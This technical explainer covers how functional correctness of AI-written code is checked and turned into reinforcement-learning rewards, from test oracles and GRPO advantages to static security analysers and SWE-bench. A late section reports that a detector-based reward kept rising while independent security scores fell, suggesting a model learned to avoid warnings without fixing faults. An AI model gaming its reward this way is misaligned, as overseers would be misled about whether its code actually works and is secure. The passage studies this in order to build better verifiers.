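# Functional correctness in AI-generated code: general checks, task-specific checks, and rewards built on them

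## What functional correctness means and how a check becomes a reward

A program is functionally correct if it does what its task requires on every input the task covers. A sorting program, for example, must return every list complete and in order. If it loses duplicates in some lists, it is not functionally correct, however fast or tidy it is. Functional correctness is separate from other qualities, such as the program's resistance to attack or how easily another programmer can read and change it.

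Functional correctness matters to anyone who uses reinforcement learning to train a large language model to write code. The model, called the policy, writes programs. An automatic procedure, the verifier, gives each program a score, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring programs become more likely. A training run produces far more programs than people could read, so the verifier has to replace human review.

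Some requirements can be checked with a general checker, which applies one fixed rule to any program without information about its task. Many general checkers use static analysis, which inspects a program's text and structure without running it. MyPy, a static analyser for Python programs, finds missing type annotations (labels for the kind of value a function takes or returns) and mismatches such as dividing a piece of text by a number. Functional correctness is harder to check this way because what counts as correct changes with every task. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave that reason in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* for using unit tests to judge correctness, although they had built general detectors for security and maintainability. Correctness usually needs a task-specific check, which uses information about the particular task.

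### A query that can be safe and still wrong

A database search with a price condition, one of the tasks Yao and colleagues used to train their REAL system, shows the difference. In an adapted version, a visitor to a hotel's website enters a room type and a price limit, and the program must list every room that is of that type or costs no more than the limit. That sentence is the task's specification, a statement of what the program must do. A specification can also be written as logic: a room belongs in the list exactly when *type = T* or *price ≤ L*, where "or" includes rooms that meet both conditions.

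Here are three attempts in Python. The text in quotation marks is SQL, the standard language for database queries.

```
# 1. Pasted input, AND
query = f"SELECT id FROM rooms WHERE type = '{kind}' AND price <= {limit}"
cursor.execute(query)

# 2. Safe, but AND
query = "SELECT id FROM rooms WHERE type = ? AND price <= ?"
cursor.execute(query, (kind, limit))

# 3. Safe, and OR
query = "SELECT id FROM rooms WHERE type = ? OR price <= ?"
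cursor.execute(query, (kind, limit))
```

The first version pastes the visitor's words straight into the query. A visitor who types `100 OR 1=1` as the price limit changes the query's meaning and gets every room in the database. This is SQL injection, and it can expose private data if the table contains any. The second version uses question marks as placeholders, which the database library fills with values that it never treats as part of the command. This prevents injection, but the query still joins the conditions with AND, so it leaves out cheap singles and expensive doubles. The third version prevents injection and also returns the right rooms.

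Yao and colleagues saw the same progression in a half-billion-parameter model during training. Its early code was vulnerable to injection and used AND, its later code was safe but still used AND, and its final code used OR. The reward for code quality levelled off before the reward for correctness did.

A static analyser can catch the first version by tracing the visitor's input to the database call and finding no safeguard along the way. It cannot distinguish the second from the third, because the input reaches the database by the same protected route in both. Comparing the text with a correct answer also helps little, because the two queries differ by one word. To tell them apart, the check has to specify that this task requires OR.

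### Where the right answer comes from

Programmers usually supply such facts through unit tests. *Oracle Testing* (2020), an essay in the newsletter Computer Things, gives the example `assert mult(2,3) == 6` and points out that it combines an input for the program with an expected value to compare with the output. For the hotel, a test might set up a small database with a single room at 80, a double at 150 and a suite at 300, then search for rooms that are doubles or cost up to 100. The right answer is the single and the double. The OR query returns both and the AND query returns nothing, so only the OR query passes.

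Test inputs are easier to produce than the correct outputs. Software can generate thousands of random hotels in a second, but something must still determine which rooms each list should contain. A test oracle is whatever decides whether a program's output on a given input is right. In the small test above, the oracle is a list that a person worked out by hand. Another common oracle is a reference solution, which is a program that people trust to be correct. The tester runs it and the new program on the same inputs and compares the outputs. For a repair to existing software, the reference is often a patch, which some papers call the gold patch.

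The difficulty of finding an oracle is older than language models. Weyuker (1982), in *On Testing Non-Testable Programs*, dealt with programs for which no practical oracle exists, and Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015), in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, traced the term "test oracle" to work by William Howden in 1978. Their survey found that the automation of oracles had received much less attention than the automation of test inputs, and that it held back automated testing as a whole. They sorted 694 publications by where the oracle came from:

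- A formal specification supplied it in 317.
- In 245, researchers derived it from something else, such as documentation or an earlier version of the program.
- Another 76 used an implicit oracle, the kind that needs no knowledge of the task because it looks for obvious faults such as crashes.
- The remaining 56 dealt with having no automatic oracle at all, which leaves a person to judge the output.

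An implicit oracle is in effect a general checker. It would miss the error in the hotel example, because the AND query runs without crashing and returns a well-formed list.

Barr and colleagues also define an oracle precisely, as a function that takes a record of what a tester did to a program and what the tester observed, and returns true or false. It may have no answer for some records. They compare every real oracle with an imaginary one, the ground truth, which always gives the right answer. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is right, and complete if it accepts everything that is right, but in general no oracle is both.

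Even the ground truth can be disputed. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) rejects the assumption that each system has a single true oracle, because software engineering is partly a social process and engineers can have different ideas of the right behaviour. For example, a test author who reads "doubles or rooms up to 100" as leaving out doubles that cost 90 will write a test that fails the third query.

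### Two ways for a check to be wrong

A verifier can make two mistakes. A false positive is wrong code that it accepts, and a false negative is correct code that it rejects. In the hotel example, if the test database holds only a double at 90 and a suite at 300, the queries with AND and OR return the same one room, so the wrong query passes. A false negative can occur if the test compares the output with the expected list item by item. SQL does not guarantee the order of results unless the query specifies one, so the right query can fail for returning the right rooms in a different order.

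Software testers and security analysts often use "false positive" and "false negative" in the opposite sense from researchers who work on rewards. To testers and analysts, the "positive" is the alarm, whereas in work on rewards it is the reward. In *A Methodological Analysis of Empirical Studies in Quantum Software Testing* (2026), a false positive is a passing test that the oracle reports as failing, and security analysts use the term for warnings about sound code. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of verifier errors, define the false-positive rate as the probability that an incorrect response receives the reward, and the false-negative rate as the probability that a correct one does not. Kaner, in *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, uses the plainer terms "miss" and "false alarm". "False alarm" is the better name for an analyser's warning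 about sound code. If that warning leads the verifier to withhold the reward, the verifier has produced a false negative.

### From a test run to a number

Turning a set of tests into a reward takes very little code. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a minimal version of about twenty lines. The code writes the candidate program and the tests to a temporary folder, runs the tests with a three-second limit, and returns 1 if they all pass or 0 if there is any failure, crash or timeout. According to the book, a production system also needs a hardened sandbox (a sealed environment in which untrusted code can do no damage) and limits on resources and network access.

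Let a test suite consist of inputs *I*₁ to *I*ₘ with expected outputs *O*₁ to *O*ₘ. The reward for a program *C* is 1 if running *C* on *I*ⱼ gives *O*ⱼ for every *j*, and 0 otherwise. *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* (2026) states that this reward is reliable only if the suite is complete and its expected outputs can be trusted. The second condition is the oracle problem again. The first can't be met for most tasks. In the hotel example, there is no end to the hotels, room types and price limits that someone could try. A real suite therefore covers only a sample of the possible inputs, and the reward measures whether the program gives the expected outputs on that sample.

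### Comparing programs within a group

A reward of 1 or 0 does not yet tell the training algorithm how far to change the policy. Many current systems settle that with Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics problems. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO does without that network and compares several answers to the same task with one another. The loop runs as follows:

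1. The trainer picks a task and samples a group of *G* programs from the current policy. The DeepSeekMath experiments used 64 samples for each question; 8 and 16 are common.
2. The verifier checks each program and assigns its reward.
3. The algorithm converts each reward into an advantage, a number that expresses how much better or worse the program did than its group.
4. The algorithm updates the policy, making the programs with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Then the loop starts again with another task.

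The advantage of program *i* is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean(*r*₁, …, *r*_G)) / std(*r*₁, …, *r*_G)

Every token (a word or fragment of a word) in the program receives the same advantage. Training also keeps the policy from moving too far by capping the effect of any single update and adding a penalty, the KL penalty, for drifting from a reference copy of the model.

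Suppose the policy writes four programs for the hotel task and only one uses OR. With a good unit test, the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0, and their mean is 0.25. The squared distance from the mean is 0.5625 for the program that uses OR and 0.0625 for each of the other three. The average of these is 0.1875, so the standard deviation is its square root, about 0.433.

| Sampled program | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
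|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, OR | 1 | 0.75 | 1.73 |
| Safe, AND | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| Safe, AND, worded differently | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| Pasted input, AND | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

Training pushes toward the one success three times as strongly as it pushes against each failure, and the four advantages add up to zero. Some software divides the squared distances by *G* − 1 instead of *G*, which changes these advantages to 1.5 and −0.5. *OR Else* (2026) lists that choice among the things that affect the estimate. In the table, the query that is open to attack gets the same −0.58 as the query that is merely wrong, because the unit test doesn't check for injection.

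If all the rewards in a group are equal, each one equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The formula would then divide zero by zero, so implementations set the result to zero or add a tiny constant to the denominator. *ExTra* (2026) proves that the reward then contributes nothing to the update, which leaves only the KL penalty, if there is one. This happens when a task is so hard for the policy that every attempt fails, or so easy that every attempt succeeds. A weak test can also cause it. With the database of one double at 90 and one suite at 300, all four programs above pass, and the policy learns nothing about AND and OR.

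Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved that for right-or-wrong rewards the group's standard deviation sets the size of the update. With *k* successes among *G* samples, the standard deviation is √(*k*(*G* − *k*))/*G*. It is largest when the group splits evenly and zero when the group is unanimous, meaning that all samples pass or all fail. If the policy solves a task with probability *p*, a group is unanimous with probability *p*^*G* + (1 − *p*)^*G*. For groups of eight, that is under 1% when *p* is 0.5 but about 66% when *p* is 0.05. Unanimous groups are common in practice. Across 215,608 mathematics problems with measured solve rates, Bay and Yearick put their share at 44% for groups of eight.

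Two variants of GRPO handle the standard deviation differently. Dr. GRPO does not divide by it, so the advantages in the table would be 0.75 and −0.25. DAPO discards the unanimous groups and samples replacements. Neither variant checks whether the rewards are correct. As Gupta and Joshi note, GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false positives.

### How test results became rewards

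Researchers were using test results as rewards for code before GRPO existed. *CodeRL* (2022) argued that the usual training, in which a model imitates correct programs paired with task descriptions, ignores useful signals. Its reward had four levels: +1.0 for a program that passes every test, −0.3 for one that runs but fails a test, −0.6 for one that stops with an error while running, and −1.0 for one that does not compile. CodeRL used programs collected in advance, whereas Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *RLTF*, had the model write new programs throughout training. They also added a graded reward of −0.3 plus 1.3 times the share of tests passed, which gives 0.35 to a program that passes half its tests, and applied part of the penalty to the line that caused an error.

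The approach then spread well beyond code. Gupta and Joshi credit the training recipe Tülu 3 with naming it "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", or RLVR. They credit the model DeepSeek-R1, which combined such rewards with GRPO, with making it popular. Willison (2025) dates the start of the wider shift to OpenAI's o1 models in September 2024. By the end of 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted by Willison, called RLVR the "de facto new major stage" of training. In *The State Of LLMs 2025*, Raschka (2025) judged that reasoning models trained with RLVR and GRPO had essentially dominated the year's development.

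## Deciding which requirements a general checker can judge

Writing one checker for all tasks takes far less work than writing tests for each of them, so anyone building a reward needs to know which requirements one checker can judge. Yao and colleagues, who designed the REAL system, argue that unit tests cover little and take a lot of work to write for each problem, while program analysis can find a broad range of faults without task-specific work. They therefore used general detectors for security and maintainability, but kept unit tests for functional correctness because they considered universal detectors for it hard to develop.

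This division is a good starting point, but it makes correctness look easier to check and security look more general than they are. No checker can judge correctness from the code alone, however sophisticated it is, and many security requirements also depend on the task.

### How REAL's detectors work

REAL's security detectors use information flow analysis. A source is a place where untrusted data enters a program, such as a form field. A sink is an operation where that data can do harm, such as a database call. To find SQL injection, the detector works in four steps:

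1. It rewrites the program in static single assignment form, in which each variable receives a value only once. If the original program sets a variable twice, the rewritten one has two variables, which makes it clear which value reaches which line.
2. It marks user inputs as sources and database calls as sinks.
3. It searches the control flow graph, a map of the orders in which the program's statements can run, for a path that carries data from a source to a sink.
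4. It reports a vulnerability if it finds such a path with no recognised safeguard, such as a parameterised query.

By this procedure, the detector rejects the first hotel query and accepts the other two.

The analysis tracks the order of statements but does not analyse a function separately for each place that calls it. Yao and colleagues found this sufficient for generated programs, which are usually short and self-contained. They also chose to accept more false alarms in order to catch more faults. The detector uses conservative heuristics to recognise sanitised input (input the program has made harmless), so a sound but unusual sanitising function may still trigger a warning. The detectors cover 18 entries in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of software faults.

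For maintainability, REAL uses MyPy, which works out the type of each expression from the program's structure. Yao and colleagues give the example of a temperature converter that declares `T` as text and then computes `(T * 9/5) + 32`. Python can multiply text by nine, which repeats it nine times, but it can't divide the result by five. MyPy reports the division and the function's missing return type. It wouldn't detect the mistake if the formula added 23 instead of 32, because both are numbers.

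### Why the code alone cannot settle correctness

Consider a function that takes a list of room prices:

```
def choose(prices):
    return min(prices)
```

A function that returns the lowest price is correct if the task asks for the lowest price and wrong if the task asks for the highest. Let *g* be any checker that takes only a program's text and returns "accept" or "reject". Because the text is the same for both tasks, *g* must return the same verdict for both. Accepting the function is a false positive on the highest-price task, and rejecting it is a false negative on the lowest-price task. When the two tasks are equally common, *g* is right about this function half the time.

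The argument holds however powerful *g* is. A perfect analyser could prove that `choose` returns the smallest element of every non-empty list, but it could not determine whether the user wanted the smallest element. The checker needs the task as a second input, computing *g*(program, task) instead of *g*(program).

Program analysis is also limited by undecidability, which means that for many questions about what programs do, no algorithm can give the right answer for every program. *Helping LLMs Improve Code Generation Using Feedback from Testing and Static Analysis* (Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues, 2024) cites this limit to explain why Infer, an analyser from Meta, both misses real faults and reports faults that do not exist. Better analysis can reduce such errors on the programs people write, but it cannot make up for a checker not having been given the task.

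Names and comments can help reveal an error only because they carry information about the task. If a function called `highest_price` returned the lowest price, a reader would suspect a mistake. But in reinforcement learning the policy writes the name, so a policy that misreads a request for the highest price can write a function called `lowest_price` that matches its name and is still wrong.

### General procedures and task-specific information

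Test runners and proof checkers need information specific to each task, so they are not general checkers. The same test runner can test any program, but it needs inputs and expected outputs for each task. Similarly, one proof checker can check every proof, but someone must specify what each program should do.

Some tools mix general checks with task-specific ones. FALCON, introduced in *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (Le, Jang and colleagues, 2026), runs attack scripts against a program and examines a record of what the program did. Its 21 fixed detectors all run automatically. The one for SQL injection looks for the attacker's text inside the query that reaches the database, which requires no information about the task. Others depend on information from the task. The detector for unsafe redirects compares the destination with the task's list of allowed sites,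 the one for authorisation checks against the users the task bars from a resource, and the one for encryption keys uses the task's minimum key size.

### A scale from general to task-specific

The requirements on a program therefore form a scale, according to how much a checker must know besides the code.

| Requirement | Information needed besides the code | What a general checker can establish |
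|---|---|---|
| No crashes, type errors or timeouts | The language's rules and a time limit | A failure usually means an error, but a pass is weak evidence of correctness |
| Memory safety | The language's rules | Most of the requirement, subject to the analyser's own errors |
| No injection | Lists of sources, sinks and safeguards for the language and its libraries | Most of the requirement, subject to the same errors |
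| Safe configuration | Where and how the program will run | That a setting is often dangerous |
| Access control | Who may do what in this application | At most that a familiar kind of check is present |
| Business logic and other functional behaviour | The task's specification | Only faults that would be wrong in any program |

**Crashes, type errors and timeouts** are the implicit oracles of the previous section. *Classifying the Correctness of Generated White-Box Tests* (2017) gives the example of a segmentation fault, which occurs when a program tries to use memory it isn't allowed to access, and also mentions general contracts, such as the rule that an object must equal itself. Automatic test generators usually produce many tests that pass all such checks, but passing them doesn't show that the program's behaviour is right. *Fail-Aware and Explainable Test Oracle Prediction* (2026) makes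 the same point about fuzzing, which runs a program on many inputs to see whether it crashes or hangs. Fuzzing needs no specification, but it can miss a program that returns the wrong answer without crashing or hanging.

Failing a general check can reveal an error in a program, but passing doesn't show that the program does its task. A general checker might also count correct behavior as a failure. For example, a booking function may have to raise an error when someone enters a negative number of nights, and a web server is supposed to keep running until someone stops it.

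Dolcetti and colleagues applied both kinds of check to the same programs. They adapted 100 Python exercises to C, had four open models solve them, ran tests written for each exercise, and used Infer to look for faults such as memory leaks and writes beyond the end of an array. Depending on the model, 46% to 65% of the programs showed no correctness problem in the tests, while 87% to 96% had no fault that Infer could find. The models are old, and newer ones would pass more of the tests, but the gap still illustrates how much incorrect code can pass a general checker.

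**Memory safety and injection.** Writing past the end of an array is a mistake whatever the program is for. Injection is nearly as general. Duarte, Oke and colleagues explain in *ABSENTIA* (2026) that an analyst can define it once for a language and its libraries, by listing the functions that read untrusted input and the operations that must not receive it unchecked. The definition then applies to every program in that language. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2026), a survey of 246 security analysers, found that most track data flow and that they repeatedly target such faults, including SQL injection, cross-site scripting (untrusted text that runs as code in another visitor's browser) and buffer overflows. Only 11.8% of the analysers were claimed to have found an exploitable vulnerability.

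Static rules work best when the program contains dangerous code that they can match. *SPLASH* (2026) notes that analysers are good at detecting database queries built by concatenating strings, but that a missing check often leaves no pattern for a rule to match.

**Safe configuration.** Some rules flag code that is dangerous in many programs but required in others. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) studied such a conflict on BaxBench, a benchmark of web applications. Its tasks require each server to listen on the address 0.0.0.0, which lets computers outside the server's container reach it. The analyser Semgrep has a rule against this setting.

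Lunghi and colleagues passed Semgrep's warnings to models as they wrote code, and told them to follow the advice only if it did not conflict with the task. The models still removed the required setting in 79 of 83 cases. With DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, the share of working applications fell from 65.9% to 48.0%. The share that attackers could exploit fell from 32.1% to 22.2%, largely because an unreachable application cannot be attacked. A reward built on this Semgrep rule would penalise every server that followed the specification.

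**Access control.** Broken access control has topped the security organisation OWASP's list of web application risks since 2021. Whether access control is broken depends heavily on the application, as correctness does in the `min` example. Duarte and colleagues describe a web page that requires the user to log in and then displays whichever invoice the user asks for by number. If invoices are private, this is a serious flaw, because any customer can read another customer's invoices. The same code is correct if the application treats invoices as shared documents.

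The access-control rules in Semgrep and in CodeQL, GitHub's analyser, check for a conventional guard, such as a login requirement, but cannot establish that it is the right guard for the data behind it. In *Suspected Until Inspected*, Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026) found a flaw of this kind in a popular business-intelligence platform. Before deleting an access token, a credential that lets other software use the platform, the code checked whether the user had permission. However, it ran the check on a description that it had filled in with the user's own identity, so the check always passed, and anyone who learned the identifier of another user's token could delete it. The language model that Yang and colleagues used was given this code and reported no flaw.

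*AutoCedar* (2026) states that whether one user reading another's record is a defect depends on a policy that is not written in the code. General tests do no better than static rules at finding such defects. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026), a survey, notes that authentication bypasses and business logic flaws do not cause crashes or compilation errors, so checks that look for those miss them.

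REAL's list of 18 weaknesses includes missing and incorrect authorisation. Without the application's policy, a detector can at best look for signs of these faults, so a general checker cannot fully judge every weakness on the list.

Duarte and colleagues compared their ABSENTIA system with CodeQL, Semgrep and an AI agent on 30 published access-control flaws from 25 open-source projects. CodeQL and Semgrep found none of the flaws, although Semgrep alone produced 6,398 warnings. The agent, which was told to audit the whole project, found 3. ABSENTIA found 19 using the same model. It lists every route (an address at which the application accepts requests), uses the rest of the code to infer what each one should guarantee, and tries to construct a request that would break the guarantee. A security reviewer checked a sample of its other reports and confirmed 42% of them.

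Yang and colleagues' FLINT system also combines a model with a fixed procedure. The model identifies each access to stored data and the checks that protect it, and a separate program traces where the values in those checks come from. On 69 pairs of vulnerable and repaired code, FLINT flagged 85.2% of the vulnerable versions, compared with 46.7% for the same model alone.

Both systems can be used on many applications, but they get the policy from the application itself. The projects in Duarte and colleagues' benchmark had a median of 151,000 lines of server code, which gave the model plenty of evidence about who owned what. A short program written for a training task has no surrounding code to provide that evidence, so whoever writes the task has to state who may do what.

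**Business logic.** The rules an organisation sets for itself, such as when a hotel guest can cancel for free, are at the far end of the scale. The choice between AND and OR in the hotel search is also business logic.

### How accurate general checkers are on generated code

A general requirement can still be hard to check. Yao and colleagues built their own detectors partly because they found CodeQL "unexpectedly ineffective" on SecCodePLT+, their collection of security-sensitive tasks. Other researchers have since measured how often tools like CodeQL are wrong.

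The accuracy of a reward depends on both the share of insecure programs the analyser flags and the share of safe programs it flags by mistake. Rewarding a program whose fault the analyser missed is a false positive, and withholding the reward from a safe program because of a false alarm is a false negative.

*Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) compared CodeQL and Semgrep with human judgement on 1,080 programs written by GPT-4o. Reviewers checked each program for the one weakness its task was designed to provoke, and found it in 39% of them. CodeQL caught 34% of the vulnerable programs and Semgrep caught 54%. About a third of CodeQL's warnings and half of Semgrep's were false alarms.

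Semgrep's verdicts on individual programs matched the reviewers' only 65% of the time, even though it rated 60% of the programs secure and the reviewers rated 61% secure. These errors would not show up in a benchmark that reports only the total, but they would affect a reward, which depends on each verdict.

Lunghi and colleagues tested Semgrep together with Bandit, an analyser for Python, on programs that already worked. They judged security independently of the analysers, using security tests on SecEvalPlus, live attacks on BaxBench and a language model on RiskyPy. The table gives their results for DeepSeek-V4.1-flash beside those of the other studies. The false-alarm rates for Lunghi and colleagues and for Firouzi and Ghafari are calculated from the precision, recall and share of insecure programs that each study published.

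| Study and code | Analyser | Insecure programs flagged | Safe programs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firouzi and Ghafari, GPT-4o programs | CodeQL | 34% | 11% |
| Firouzi and Ghafari, GPT-4o programs | Semgrep | 54% | 32% |
| Le and colleagues, CWEval | CodeQL | 34% | 18% |
| Lunghi and colleagues, SecEvalPlus | Semgrep and Bandit | 4% | 2% |
| Lunghi and colleagues, BaxBench | Semgrep and Bandit | 32% | 36% |
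| Lunghi and colleagues, RiskyPy | Semgrep and Bandit | 94% | 86% |

The analysers raised almost no warnings on SecEvalPlus, although 62% of the working programs failed at least one security test. On BaxBench, they flagged safe applications slightly more often than exploitable ones. On RiskyPy, they flagged 94% of the unsafe programs, but also 86% of the safe ones. RiskyPy's tasks were selected because analysers raised warnings on solutions to them, so a high detection rate was to be expected.

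The RiskyPy figures also depend on an uncertain standard. When two experienced engineers labelled the same 50 programs as secure or not, they agreed on only 33. The judge model's labels matched each engineer's slightly more often than the engineers' labels matched each other.

Analysers also give conflicting results. In *LLM-CSEC* (2025), CodeQL found 37 types of weakness in a set of generated C and C++ programs, while Snyk Code found 10. When the researchers set up the models as secure coding assistants, CodeQL's count fell to 29 and Snyk Code's rose to 12, so the two counts supported opposite conclusions about whether the change had helped. *PurpCode* (2025) describes a program in which CodeQL reported a problem with a variable but missed uncontrolled resource consumption, a more dangerous fault that Amazon's analyser CodeGuru caught.

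Language models that read the source code catch more faults but raise more false alarms. In tests by Le and colleagues on CWEval, a benchmark of 119 security-critical tasks, three such models caught 70% to 73% of the insecure cases and wrongly flagged 37% to 51% of the safe ones. FALCON, which runs the program and applies fixed rules, caught 97% of the insecure cases and wrongly flagged only 2% of the safe ones. For this measurement, however, it used the benchmark's own attack inputs. In ordinary use, a model has to invent the attacks. When GPT-5.4 did so, FALCON found violations in 20% of tasks with one attack per task and in 40% with 10 to 20, so a program that withstands a few attacks may still be vulnerable.

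An analyser's verdict can also be misleading when the program does not work. An empty file, for example, has no injection flaw. *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (2026) found that analysers disproportionately rated broken code as secure. CodeQL rated 54.6% of the output of SafeCoder, a method for training models to write safer code, as secure. When the researchers combined several analysers with functional tests, only 10.2% was both functional and secure.

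Results vary widely between the rules behind these averages, so it makes sense to choose rules one at a time. When Lunghi and colleagues passed warnings to DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, one rule asked for a safer replacement for Python's standard XML parser. Following it solved the security problem in 30 of 99 cases and broke the program in 2. Following the rule against listening on 0.0.0.0 solved the problem in none of 78 cases and broke the program in 18. Lunghi and colleagues recommend using rules that have a clear, local fix, and removing warnings that conflict with the specification before passing the rest to the model.

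### Detectors and safety tests as rewards

Yao and colleagues compared their detector with the main alternative for a security reward, safety tests written for each task. *DualGauge* (2025) explains that such tests must include an attack, because a vulnerable program and a secure one usually behave identically on normal inputs. Even under attack, the two programs may produce the same output. In one of the paper's examples, both returned nothing and exited normally, but the vulnerable one had first opened a forbidden file. A static detector can examine that code path without needing an input that triggers it.

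For the comparison, Yao and colleagues trained models with the same functional tests but different security rewards. These are the results for a three-billion-parameter model on the 164 test tasks of SecCodePLT+:

| Security reward | Functional | Secure according to the detector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety tests for each task | 65.2% | 46.3% | 24.4% |
| REAL's detector | 73.8% | 84.8% | 60.4% |

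The gap was smaller on SafeSQL, the paper's set of database tasks. There, 84.7% of programs met both requirements after training with the detector, compared with 74.1% after training with safety tests.

The detector that supplied the reward also decided which programs counted as secure in the final evaluation, so only one of the two models was trained on the measure used to grade it. If that model learned to avoid warnings without removing the underlying faults, its security score would still rise. The functional results do not have this problem because they came from unit tests for both models, and there the detector-trained model's advantage was smaller, at 8.6 percentage points.

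Lunghi and colleagues found that this kind of evaluation can greatly exaggerate an improvement. They compared four ways of guiding models with analysers, across three models, on RiskyPy. All 12 combinations produced significantly more programs that worked and had no analyser warnings, but only 2 produced significantly more programs that worked and were secure by the independent standard.

Le and colleagues tested REAL's analyser as a reward under a stricter evaluation. They trained models on SecCodePLT+ and graded them with the benchmark's functional and safety tests, which none of the rewards had used. With REAL's analyser as the security reward, 38.75% of programs from a three-billion-parameter model and 57.13% from a seven-billion-parameter model were both functional and secure. In the smaller model, the reward kept rising during training, while the score on these independent tests eventually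 fell.

REAL's 60.4% cannot be directly corrected to 38.75%, because Le and colleagues used GRPO and Yao and colleagues used PPO. Le and colleagues also did not train a model with safety tests as the reward, so their experiment does not show whether the tests would have been a better reward than the detector. Static analysis may still be useful as feedback. In a separate experiment, they gave a model CodeQL's warnings over five rounds of repair, and the share of programs that passed hidden functional and security tests rose by 6.7 percentage points. A fair comparison of the two rewards would require training one model with each and grading both with attacks that were not used in training either model.

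## Writing tests for each task

Most rewards for functional correctness come from tests, and someone has to build a test suite for every task. The builder chooses an oracle, generates inputs, computes the expected outputs and decides which other outputs are correct. Finally, the builder removes tests that reject correct code or accept any code.

### Choosing the oracle

The choice usually depends on what already exists for the task.

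| Oracle | What the builder needs | Number of tests | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written examples | A person to work out each answer | A few per task | They miss cases the writer did not think of |
| Reference solution | A trusted program for the same task | Unlimited | Its mistakes become expected outputs |
| Existing program to reproduce | The working program and its documentation | Unlimited | Its bugs count as correct behaviour |
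| Tests from a real code change | A project whose developers added tests with the change | As many as the developers wrote | They may fit one solution too closely or leave behaviour unchecked |

People wrote the tests for the early benchmarks by hand. MBPP, a collection of 974 short Python tasks, has three tests for each, according to *Improving LLM Code Generation via Requirement-Aware Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2026). *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) describes an error that a small test suite missed. One task in HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems, asks for the elements that two lists share, in sorted order. ChatGPT's program sorted them but then converted the result to a Python set, which does not preserve order. The program passed because HumanEval's inputs produced only sets that Python happens to list in order,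 such as {2, 3, 4}. Given two copies of the list [6, 8, 1], it returns 8, 1, 6.

To find such errors, Liu, Xia and colleagues ran HumanEval's reference solutions on many new inputs and compared the outputs with those of the models' programs. They also found that some of the reference solutions were wrong.

An existing program can serve as an oracle even if nobody has written down everything it does. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) contains 200 tasks in which a model receives a compiled program and its documentation, but not the source code, and must write a program that behaves the same way. The originals range from small command-line tools to the database SQLite and the video software FFmpeg. To write the tests, an agent (a model that can run commands and react to the results) runs the original on many inputs and records what the program prints, how it exits and which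 files it changes. The test suites have a median of 770 tests. The tests check only behaviour, so a solution can use a different design or programming language and still pass.

The model can also run the original program to see how it handles an unusual case that the documentation does not explain. However, to pass, a copy has to reproduce any bug that the tests exercise, and it can pass even if it is orders of magnitude slower than the original. In May 2026, none of the nine models that Yang, Lieret and colleagues tried passed every test on any task. The best model passed at least 95% of the tests on 3% of tasks.

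### How SWE-bench uses developers' tests

Programmers on the website GitHub propose changes to a project as pull requests. Many pull requests resolve an issue, which is a bug report or a request for a feature, and many include tests. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, turned such changes into tasks:

1. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects.
2. They kept those that the developers had accepted, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's test files.
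3. They added each pull request's tests to the old code and ran them. Then they applied the rest of the change and ran the tests again.
4. They kept the task if at least one test failed before the change and passed after it, and if the code installed and ran without errors.

This left 2,294 tasks. A model receives the issue and the old code and writes a patch. The benchmark's software then applies the patch and runs two groups of tests. The fail-to-pass tests check whether the patch resolves the issue, and a median of 51 other tests check whether existing features still work. As *Kozuchi Agent* (2026) explains, a patch counts as a solution only if it passes both groups.

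A fail-to-pass test correctly fails on the old code and passes on the developer's patch, but this doesn't show that it will give the right result on other patches. About 60% of the tasks have only one such test, so whether a patch counts as resolving the issue depends on a single test. The developer's tests may also check details that the issue never mentions, such as the wording of an error message. Software engineers removed tasks with vague issues or overly strict tests to produce SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks, according to *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026).

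### Generating inputs

Every new valid input gives a new test when a reference solution or an existing program supplies the expected output. Liu, Xia and colleagues built EvalPlus to produce these tests. A language model is given the reference solution and generates a few difficult inputs. A simple program then varies them by changing numbers by one and by removing, repeating or replacing list items and pieces of text. EvalPlus increased the average number of tests per HumanEval task from 9.6 to 764.1. The measured success rates of the 26 models in the study fell by as much as 28.9%.

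Tests must use only inputs that the task allows. EvalPlus enforces this with contracts, which are short checks such as `assert n > 0`. Task descriptions often omit such conditions. *HarnessLLM* (2025) cites an MBPP+ task that asks for the length of the longest palindromic subsequence of a string but does not specify whether the string can be empty. A test that uses an empty string requires programs to match whatever the reference solution happens to do, so a reasonable program may fail.

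Language models also have trouble writing out large valid inputs by hand. He, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *HARDTESTGEN*, therefore had a model write programs that generate inputs for competition problems. Their pipeline combines several methods:

- The model writes ten small inputs directly.
- It writes a generator that produces random inputs within the allowed ranges, and the pipeline runs it 20 times.
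- If the answers fall into categories, such as "yes" and "no", the model instead writes a generator for each category. Otherwise, every random input might have the same answer.
- The model describes flawed solutions, works out when they would fail, and writes generators for those cases.

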